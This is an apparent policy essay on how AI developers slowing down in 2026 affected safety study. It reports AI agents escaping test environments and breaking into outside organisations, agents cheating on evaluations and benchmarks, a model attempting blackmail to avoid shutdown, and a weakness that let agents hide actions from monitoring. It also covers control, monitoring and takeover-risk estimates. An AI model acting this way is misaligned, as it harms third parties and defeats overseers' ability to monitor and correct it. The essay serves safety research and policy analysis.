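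### A comparison that would isolate rivalry

Hill and Stein could compare scientists who raced with scientists who had little reason to. Every frontier developer has rivals, so a similar comparison has to use moments when competition suddenly increases and little else changes, such as when a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model.

Each developer would file a plan with an outside assessor before testing a model for release, listing the tests, the staff and the intended end date. Some of these models would still be in testing when a rival unexpectedly released a new leading model. The assessor would compare how far developers departed from their plans in those cases and in cases without a surprise release. The cost of tests, the number of specialists and the quality of automated tools would be much the same the day before the surprise release and the day after, so they could not explain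 a difference.

The assessor could also look at models that the developer was testing only for its own research. These would serve as a comparison group, like the structural-genomics groups. Suppose that every plan allows four weeks of testing. Models meant for sale get 3.8 weeks if no rival intervenes and 3 weeks if one does, while research models get 3.8 and 3.7 weeks. A rival's unexpected intervention then shortens testing by 0.8 weeks for models meant for sale and 0.1 weeks for research models, so the estimated effect of competition for customers is 0.7 weeks. The assessor should count cancelled tests as well as lost days, because the biologists who faced a rival planned to cut their time far more than their checks.

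A rival's release may keep outside testers busy, so the comparison should cover only the developer's own staff. The release may also make a dangerous capability available to everyone, in which case a developer might reasonably spend less time testing for that capability. The assessor should therefore look separately at tests for dangers that the rival's model does not pose.

The bigger difficulty is the small number of cases. The lead in Epoch AI's index changes only about seven times a year, and sometimes the new leading model comes from the same developer as the previous one. Unless the effect is large, the assessor would need records from several developers over several years.

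This comparison would also miss haste that is already part of the plan. A developer that expects a new rival every seven weeks may plan only two weeks of testing and complete them as planned. To detect this, the assessor would have to compare plans made when a developer was well ahead with plans made when it was level with its rivals. This evidence would be weaker, because the reasons a developer is ahead may also affect how it tests.

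A survey experiment could test much sooner whether staff plan to rush their testing when they expect competition. Researchers could describe the same finished model to testing staff at several developers. They would tell some at random that a rival will launch in two weeks and the others that no launch is likely for six months, then ask each person for a test plan. Hill and Stein needed only about 300 complete answers to detect a 3.4% difference in planned checks.

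## Judging what more time with existing models would yield

The value of more time depends on how researchers would use it. A developer that waits eight weeks while its staff repeat old tests learns almost nothing and still loses eight weeks to its rivals. Three questions help to judge any request for more time.

- Can researchers study the problem in models that exist today? They can count how often a current model lies to users. They can't observe a far more capable model that nobody has built, although they can sometimes give a current model the fault they are worried about.
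- Will the findings hold for later models? A general method for detecting lies may work for years, but a list of the prompts that make one model lie may be useless after the next release.
- Can the staff and computers make use of the time? An extra month yields little if the developer has already moved its researchers and chips to the next model, or if they have run out of experiments worth doing.

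### Whether slowing down in 2023 would have helped

Amodei thinks that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and that early proposals for a pause lacked a good plan for using the extra time. He now believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers spent it on alignment.

Nora Belrose (2023), an AI researcher, made a stronger case against early slowing in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, half a year after GPT-4's release. She argued that alignment research depends on trying a fix, seeing how the model still misbehaves, and correcting the fix. A pause would have limited researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, and she expected it to lead to a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. She thought the field had already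 been through one such period and had come out of it believing, for example, that AI systems would rigidly pursue a single goal.

Researchers had more to learn from the models of 2023 than this suggests. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities. Researchers were already publishing on jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong). Anthropic's researchers were still working on both problems in August 2026, mostly using models small enough to run on a laptop. But AI agents that did not exist in 2023 did this research for them, so a month of study then would probably have produced less than a month does now.

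Belrose's argument about feedback is also weaker against pacing than against a pause, because under pacing developers continue to train new models. Her other main objection, that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny, hardly applies to a developer that tests a model for four more weeks.

Capability gains could also build up during a pause and then arrive together. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. A developer that trains a new model every six months uses about 1.7 times as much computing power each time. If it stops for two years while chips keep arriving, its next model uses nine times as much as its last. Researchers never see the three models in between, and may face several new faults at once in a much more capable system.

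A pause might also slow the accumulation of chips, since investors have less reason to buy chips that nobody is allowed to use for training. Developers could limit the size of the first step after a pause. But the possibility of a rush afterward is still a good reason to prefer slower, steady progress to a complete stop.

### Saving the time for later

Some people who favour slowing down AI development would not do it yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review of the debate, describes the "surgical pause", which comes just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the lead over the nearest dangerous competitor. If China were two years behind, for example, the West would pause for slightly less than two years. This would give researchers the most time with the most informative models, without losing the lead. However, people may not know when AI is about to become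 dangerous or how large the lead is, so supporters suggest being very conservative about both.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time someone is willing to provide for safety work.

| Plan | Who supports the safety work | Time or resources for it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
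| C | The leading developer | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a developer | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites his figure of about 45% for Plan D and argues that the drop in risk between Plan D and Plan A comes mostly from political will. On this view, most good safety practices are old, basic ideas that companies fail to adopt under competitive pressure, so enforcement matters more than further research.

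That may be right about basic precautions, but the figures are one researcher's tentative judgements and aren't enough to establish it. The Plan A and Plan D scenarios differ in cooperation and enforcement as well as time, so the 38-point difference doesn't show what ten years of study would be worth. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where time is short.

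*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of how a responsible developer should use a lead of 1 to 12 months under Plan C. In this draft, the developer should normally keep improving its models until they can automate both AI research and safety research. Then it should stop raising their general capability and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy enough to take over the work. If the developer stops later, its AI systems speed up safety research more, and the models it studies more closely resemble the dangerous ones.

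How much a developer gains by saving its lead for later depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a six-month lead and AI will eventually make safety research three times as fast. If the developer waits until then to use its lead, the six months produce 18 months' worth of research at today's pace. But if half the work consists of checks that people must do at their old speed, each month's worth of research takes two-thirds of a month, and the six months produce only nine months' worth. The roadmap does predict that human understanding will become the limit.

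The developer must also stop in time. Assuming a developer that misses the moment gets no extra study, waiting is better only if the chance of stopping in time is above one in three in the optimistic case, or two in three in the other. The roadmap's guess is that AI companies will tend to push past the point where they should stop.

The roadmap also lists reasons to slow down sooner. A developer might lose control of its models before they are good enough to do the safety research. It might have a lead large enough to pause twice. Or its foreign rivals might progress mainly by stealing its models and methods, so that they would slow down too and it would lose little ground.

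Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary developer, Magma. Until AI makes AI software research more than about three times as fast, Magma should scale up aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which means warning others, tightening security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, so this point may not be far off, though the two measures differ.

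This advice conflicts with Amodei's "gold mine" less than it first appears to, because a developer preparing to hand safety research to AI has to find out how well today's models do that research and how often they cheat.

### Automated researchers and ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August 2026 whether AI agents could reduce ten known alignment faults, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, invented facts and privacy violations. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the tests.

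Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closed half the gap on one test and none of it on another, its mean was zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing the fault in only one setting. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

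The best methods reduced all ten faults and, for each one, also improved the score on a further test that the agents had never seen. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every fault. However, much of a fault sometimes remained. In some sycophancy runs, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

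The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

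In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so 65% may overstate the improvement in real use. Sonnet 5 was almost as capable as the model it trained, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index to the other model's 158, so the trial is weak evidence about whether a model can align a much stronger one.

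Newer models were out by the time of the study. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic was comparing Sonnet 5 with the released Opus 4.8 by the end of June. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) also reported then that Fable 5, from a newer generation, was about to return after the government asked Anthropic to take it down. The main experiments used even older models, such as Google's Gemma 2 from 2024. They show that researchers can learn how to reduce familiar faults without the latest model, but not whether the same methods would work on it.

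These results weaken the case for more time in one respect. If agents can find a good treatment for a well-understood fault in two days, a developer doesn't need to delay a release by two months to look for one. The developer still needs the extra time for faults that have no reliable test, because the agents need a test score to improve.

Automating that harder work could make matters worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, and the developer would then release a misaligned model while believing it was safe.

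Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Others copied the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Slow experiments would also need much more time. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take five machines 15 hours. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when agents work for days. If each experiment took three days, 150 of them would take the same five machines 90 days. A developer could use more machines, but it could not run all the experiments at once, because the results of one often determine what to try next. Extra months are probably most valuable for this kind of research,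 provided the developer keeps the machines available.

### Reading words a model does not say

Interpretability can reveal faults that don't show up in a model's answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The J-lens estimates which words the numbers in a middle layer make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes in that layer affect the last layer, then averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which removes effects that occur only in a particular text.

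The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

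Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the internal signals for more than two dozen words connected with testing and fiction. The model stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. Suppressing the signals may have disturbed the model in other ways. Still, a developer that had looked only at the original answers would have seen no blackmail and overestimated how safe the model was.

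The lens also helps researchers study faults that current models may not have. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. As the model began answering ordinary requests that gave it nothing to cheat on, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". These words hardly appeared in a comparison model without that training. However, a fault that researchers put in deliberately may be easier to detect than one that develops on its own.

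The research also produced a training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when somebody interrupts a task and asks it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test about invented software bugs. When they suppressed the signals for words about ethics and reflection that had become stronger during training, the score rose to 0.22, which suggests the training worked largely by changing what the model represents internally.

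Sonnet 4.5 already had two successors when the paper appeared. Sonnet 4.6 came out in February, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Sonnet 4.6 With Enhanced Speed and Reliability* (2026). Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, six days before Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the research.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, when the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. More time with an existing model can therefore improve research that is almost finished, even when a newer model is about to replace the one it describes.

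The method is likely to outlast Sonnet 4.5 because researchers can calculate a new lens for each model. *J-Space*, an article for a general technical audience, includes a small reproduction on an open model. But the 7% blackmail rate applies only to Sonnet 4.5 in that scenario and may be quite different for Sonnet 5. The general claim that a small part of a model's internal activity carries much of its deliberate reasoning is more likely to carry over than the blackmail rate, but researchers would have to check it again on each new generation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that some readouts make no sense to people, and that well-practised bad behaviour might not show up in the lens.

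### How many findings survive the next release

The value of a longer release interval depends on how many findings carry over to the next model. Suppose that study yields 10 findings a month and that half of all findings so far still hold after each release. With a new model every two months, researchers add 20 findings between releases. Of these, 10 findings still hold after the first release. The total that still hold rises to 15 after the second release and 17.5 after the third, and it levels off at 20, since 20 old findings and 20 new ones make 40, and half of those survive. With a new model every four months, the total that carries over levels off at 40.

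More generally, if a share r survives each release and releases come T months apart, the number carried forward settles at 10T·r/(1 − r). This can take years, so the table also shows the number after one year for researchers who start from nothing.

| Share surviving each release | Settled, 2-month interval | Settled, 4-month interval | After a year, 2-month interval | After a year, 4-month interval |
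|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 90% | 180 | 360 | 84 | 98 |

Doubling the interval between models always doubles the number of settled findings, but the practical effect depends on how many of those findings still hold for the next model. If almost none do, researchers start nearly from scratch with every model, and only two more findings carry over with the longer interval. The main benefit is then more time to study and fix the current model while people are using it.

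If 90% of findings survive, the longer interval eventually adds 180 findings, but only 14 after one year. If all of them survived, the interval would make no difference, because researchers would have 120 findings after a year either way. The total time before models become dangerous would matter instead, and Amodei describes the benefit of pacing in those terms.

The calculation assumes that each new model differs from the last by the same amount, whether releases come every two months or every four. If the developer improves its models just as fast but releases them less often, each new model differs more from the last. If half of the findings survived two months of improvement, for example, a quarter might survive four months. The number carried forward would then settle at about 13 with a four-month interval, compared with 20 with a two-month interval. Fewer would carry forward because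 researchers never studied the model in between. Longer intervals therefore help most when capability grows more slowly, or when the developer lets researchers study the versions it does not release.

Nobody yet knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Chen and colleagues showed that methods carry over to larger models, and Gurnee and colleagues found similar results in models of different sizes, but neither tested how many findings still hold after a series of releases. A developer could measure this with little effort by repeating a random sample of old findings on each new model. A sample of 40 would give the share that still hold to within about 15 percentage points, enough to distinguish 10% from 50% or 90%.

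## When one developer slows down alone

A developer can make more time to study its existing models by stopping a training run, holding back a release, or moving staff from building models to studying them. OpenAI and Anthropic both did some of this in the second half of 2026. But a company can pause training without studying its models, and some of these pauses also interrupted that study. Five questions help to judge what a pause achieved.

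- What stopped? A company that "pauses training" may have stopped every run or only one kind.
- What continued? Work elsewhere in the company can make up for much of the lost progress.
- Where did the staff and computers go? If they moved to another training project, study gained nothing.
- What ended the pause? A published test result tells outsiders more than a date or the company's general satisfaction.
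- Who could check? Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but not that it hasn't trained one.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which instructs AI agents to develop attacks on software. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its AI was responsible.

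*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's response in stages. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

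OpenAI's second reason to slow down was that its Astra model might be good at cyberattacks, and on 7 August it announced that it would delay the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The run that OpenAI held back longest was for future versions of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so holding it back did not directly delay the version released on 3 September. OpenAI released that version 27 days after announcing the slowdown, but it had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't calculate how long the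 delay was.

OpenAI spent part of this period studying models. It used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked before it restarted the largest one. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation. Astra never did, though it may have recognised the tests. OpenAI could not have built these tests without investigating what its agents had done in July.

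Another pause that summer was more clearly for study, and it stopped the use of a model rather than its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew internal access to its long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed. Staff used those failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring, and only then restored limited access.

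### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent had also guessed which public benchmark its task came from and searched a copy of that benchmark for the answer. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

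OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, announcing the wider pause on 25 September. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause began later, so most of the work stopped for less than 11 days, perhaps only six.

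Unlike the August pause, this one explicitly covered evaluation. OpenAI had good reason to stop evaluations that might let an agent reach the internet, but the pause also prevented its usual tests with tools. A developer that stops testing for a week but keeps its release date has one week less to study the model.

OpenAI used the time mainly to test its own defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted research environments. They found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed. It will not continue the run in which the September incident happened, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. Instead, it plans a new run with more alignment measures.

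OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and said it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Good test results for one version evidently did not guarantee good behaviour in the next, so shortening the tests of a minor update is riskier than it looks.

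OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. In the meantime, the model it had shelved was an unusually good subject for study because it was finished and no customer was waiting for it. OpenAI's researchers could have compared the two versions to find out where the unwanted behaviour came from. But a company in a hurry to release the replacement would have had little commercial reason to keep many people working on the shelved model.

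### Anthropic in the summer and in November

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. 北京商报 reports that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards, as in OpenAI's case, and in at least one test a contractor had set up the environment wrongly.

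In response, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work.

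In August, while OpenAI was announcing its pause, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models didn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic could say this and still pause some training because "pause" covered different things. Comparing only the headlines would therefore have made the two companies seem further apart than they were.

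On 30 November Amodei announced the next slowdown, which was not a response to an incident. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

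The November moves probably affect model development more than the summer ones did. The 150 engineers moved in the summer had worked on products, so their absence mainly delayed new features. The first group moved in November came mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models), the teams that build the next model. Both sets of moves are small relative to the company. If LinkedIn's count of 5,567 employees is roughly right, 150 people are less than 3% of the staff, though a larger share of the technical teams.

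Amodei announced two further steps in the same essay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve later models' capabilities, though safety research is exempt. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

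The table applies the five questions to each step.

| Step | What stopped | What continued | Where effort went | What ends it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Risky tool use in research; two weeks of some reinforcement learning; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | Secure research systems, monitoring, alignment | New requirements set by OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
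| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and public access for programmers | Break-out tests and repairs | A confirmed fix and further attack tests | Mainly OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its public release | Work on a replacement | Not public | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Anyone, for the release |
| Anthropic, July to August | Outside cyber evaluations, some reinforcement learning, new features | Other training | Security, reliability, privacy, safeguards | Security criteria for each team | Mainly Anthropic |
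| Anthropic, delayed pretraining | The next pretraining run, until at least January | Other research, existing products | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic, perhaps its embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | A new model's work on more capable successors | Safety research; capability research with older models | No required use | The date | Anthropic, perhaps its embedded evaluators |
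| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Safety and security measures | Anthropic's judgement that these have caught up | Anyone, for the release |

Outsiders have few ways to check the answers. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. When they published their findings in October, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the fixes.

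Anthropic's delay is even harder to check, because the original start date was also private. If a company announces that it has moved a run from November to January, outsiders have to trust that the run would have started in November. Delays in chips, data or research could have caused part of the postponement, though there is no evidence that they did. A developer could remove this doubt by filing its training schedule with an outside assessor in advance.

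### How much of the time went to study

OpenAI's honeypot tests and its review of what its agents have done since the July incident both count as study, even under the strict definition. The review led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

The break-out tests in September were partly a study of existing models. They showed that agents could escape, move between systems and find ways to communicate across barriers. They also gave OpenAI some evidence about its monitoring, since the testers found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing. But repairing the flaws was security work. The most widely useful repair was probably to Brotli, a common data-compression tool, whose maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI reported a flaw. This repair protects many companies but doesn't help anyone understand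 a model.

Most of what Anthropic has reported since the summer is security work too. Besides fixing the more than 18,000 security issues, it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. These steps are good reasons for a delay because they make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape.

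Anthropic's alignment work is more of a mix of building and study. Improving the training data and the reinforcement-learning environments counts as building, even if the purpose is to make a model safer. Before using important new algorithms in training, Anthropic also assesses whether they are safe and leave a model easy enough to monitor. This assessment counts as study if staff test the algorithm in a finished model and learn how the model behaves.

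The number of people who moved is therefore a poor measure of how much time was added to studying models. Suppose 100 people move for six weeks, for a total of 600 person-weeks. If 80 of them repair systems and 20 examine models, they spend 120 person-weeks on study, compared with 480 if the proportions are reversed.

OpenAI has published slightly more than Anthropic about where its effort went. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was shifting resources towards safety, and OpenAI's later figures show faster growth in safety and alignment workweeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other work.

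### What slowing down cost

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is 0.03% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026.

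Idle chips could cost far more than the investigation. For example, if a pause left a tenth of OpenAI's computing power unused for two weeks, it would waste about $190 million. The true figure may be much lower, because a company can use the chips for other research or for serving customers while a run is on hold. The new monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI puts it at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is less than 20% of its total computing power.

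A company that slows down alone can also fall behind, and OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its pauses. In August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Meta released Muse Glimmer, xAI released Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash. During the September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first for a limited group of customers. The companies must have done most of the training for these models before OpenAI's pauses, so the releases show that customers had alternatives but are not evidence that the pauses helped anyone catch up.

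OpenAI seems to have stayed near the front. It released GPT-6 Astra six days after the held run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run to that point, on more than 100,000 chips. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and beat Anthropic's new flagship on OpenAI's own test. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* links to a report that describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more capable and cheaper, and as the first to reach a threshold for self-improvement. It came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with an earlier median of 56 days between the company's releases. The longer interval could reflect the pauses, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, or ordinary variation, since earlier intervals ranged from 28 to 126 days.

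So OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite two pauses of about two weeks or less, one run put on hold and one shelved release. It may still have lost customers or a few weeks of progress in ways the public can't see. The case is a weak test of slowing down alone, because Anthropic was slowing some of its work in the same months, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A developer would probably lose more if all its rivals carried on at full speed.

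It is too early to judge how far the six weeks set Anthropic back. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Other figures support him. A typical model leads Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, only a week longer than the time at issue. If Anthropic is improving its models almost twice as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in six weeks as it once made in nearly 12.

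However, a six-week delay to pretraining may delay the finished model by less than six weeks. Researchers who still work on training methods can improve the plan in the meantime, and the run may go faster on chips that arrive before January. The release hold also does little to slow Anthropic at first, because it had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, and a successor would not have been due until early January at OpenAI's median interval. But Amodei says that earlier setbacks in using and selling new models caused "costly delays", and claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

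Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WSOC-TV. One day's price can't show that investors welcomed the delay, particularly so soon after a volatile stock market debut. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later fell to around $1.3 trillion. Still, a listed company can evidently announce a six-week delay without its share price immediately collapsing.

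### Whether 14 days matter

The waiting period has attracted the sharpest criticism. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, assesses it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control of its AI, he calculates, a 14-day wait for each generation would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He considers that hopelessly inadequate when the company could instead stop trying to build something that might kill everyone.

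Häggström acknowledges that his 84-day figure is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's staff and older models may continue to do capability research during that time. If each new model makes that research 10% faster than the previous one did, waiting 14 days to use it delays progress by about 1.3 days, or about eight days over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed, the six waits would delay progress by 42 days.

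Amodei calls the wait an experiment and "a first small step" towards a limit on self-improvement. The argument for even a short wait is that it prevents the fastest self-improvement loop, in which a model starts to improve its successor as soon as its own training ends. People might then have no time to examine one model before it had shaped the next. The loop matters little while a generation takes months, but a fixed wait would slow development more as generations got shorter, and 14 days would be a large part of a three-week cycle.

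The wait may be more useful for study than for slowing progress. During those two weeks, Anthropic can use the new model for safety research and test it before it starts writing code for its successor. But the commitment does not require anyone to study the model, and two weeks is short compared with the two months GPT-4's testers needed to find some of its dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities. Reducing a model's mistakes, for example, can make it both safer and more capable. The experiment would be much more informative if Anthropic published which work it stopped each time, what staff found during the two weeks, and whether any finding changed how it used the model.

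Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days but will adopt a wait of only 14 days unilaterally. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published critical replies.

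Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and expects AI to bring great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Häggström disagree more about whether Anthropic is heading for disaster than about what a company should do if it is.

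They would also need to know how rivals would respond. If Anthropic stopped while the others carried on unchanged, it would remove the danger from its own models, but most of the race would continue. In Gan's simulation, the other two developers slow somewhat when one does, but the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as under a common rule. OpenAI has complained of the same uncertainty, saying it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

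## Choosing a rule that gives study more time

A rule that bound every frontier developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. But some rules under discussion would only postpone the next model, and developers could satisfy others by renaming work they already do.

### From a six-month pause to five principles

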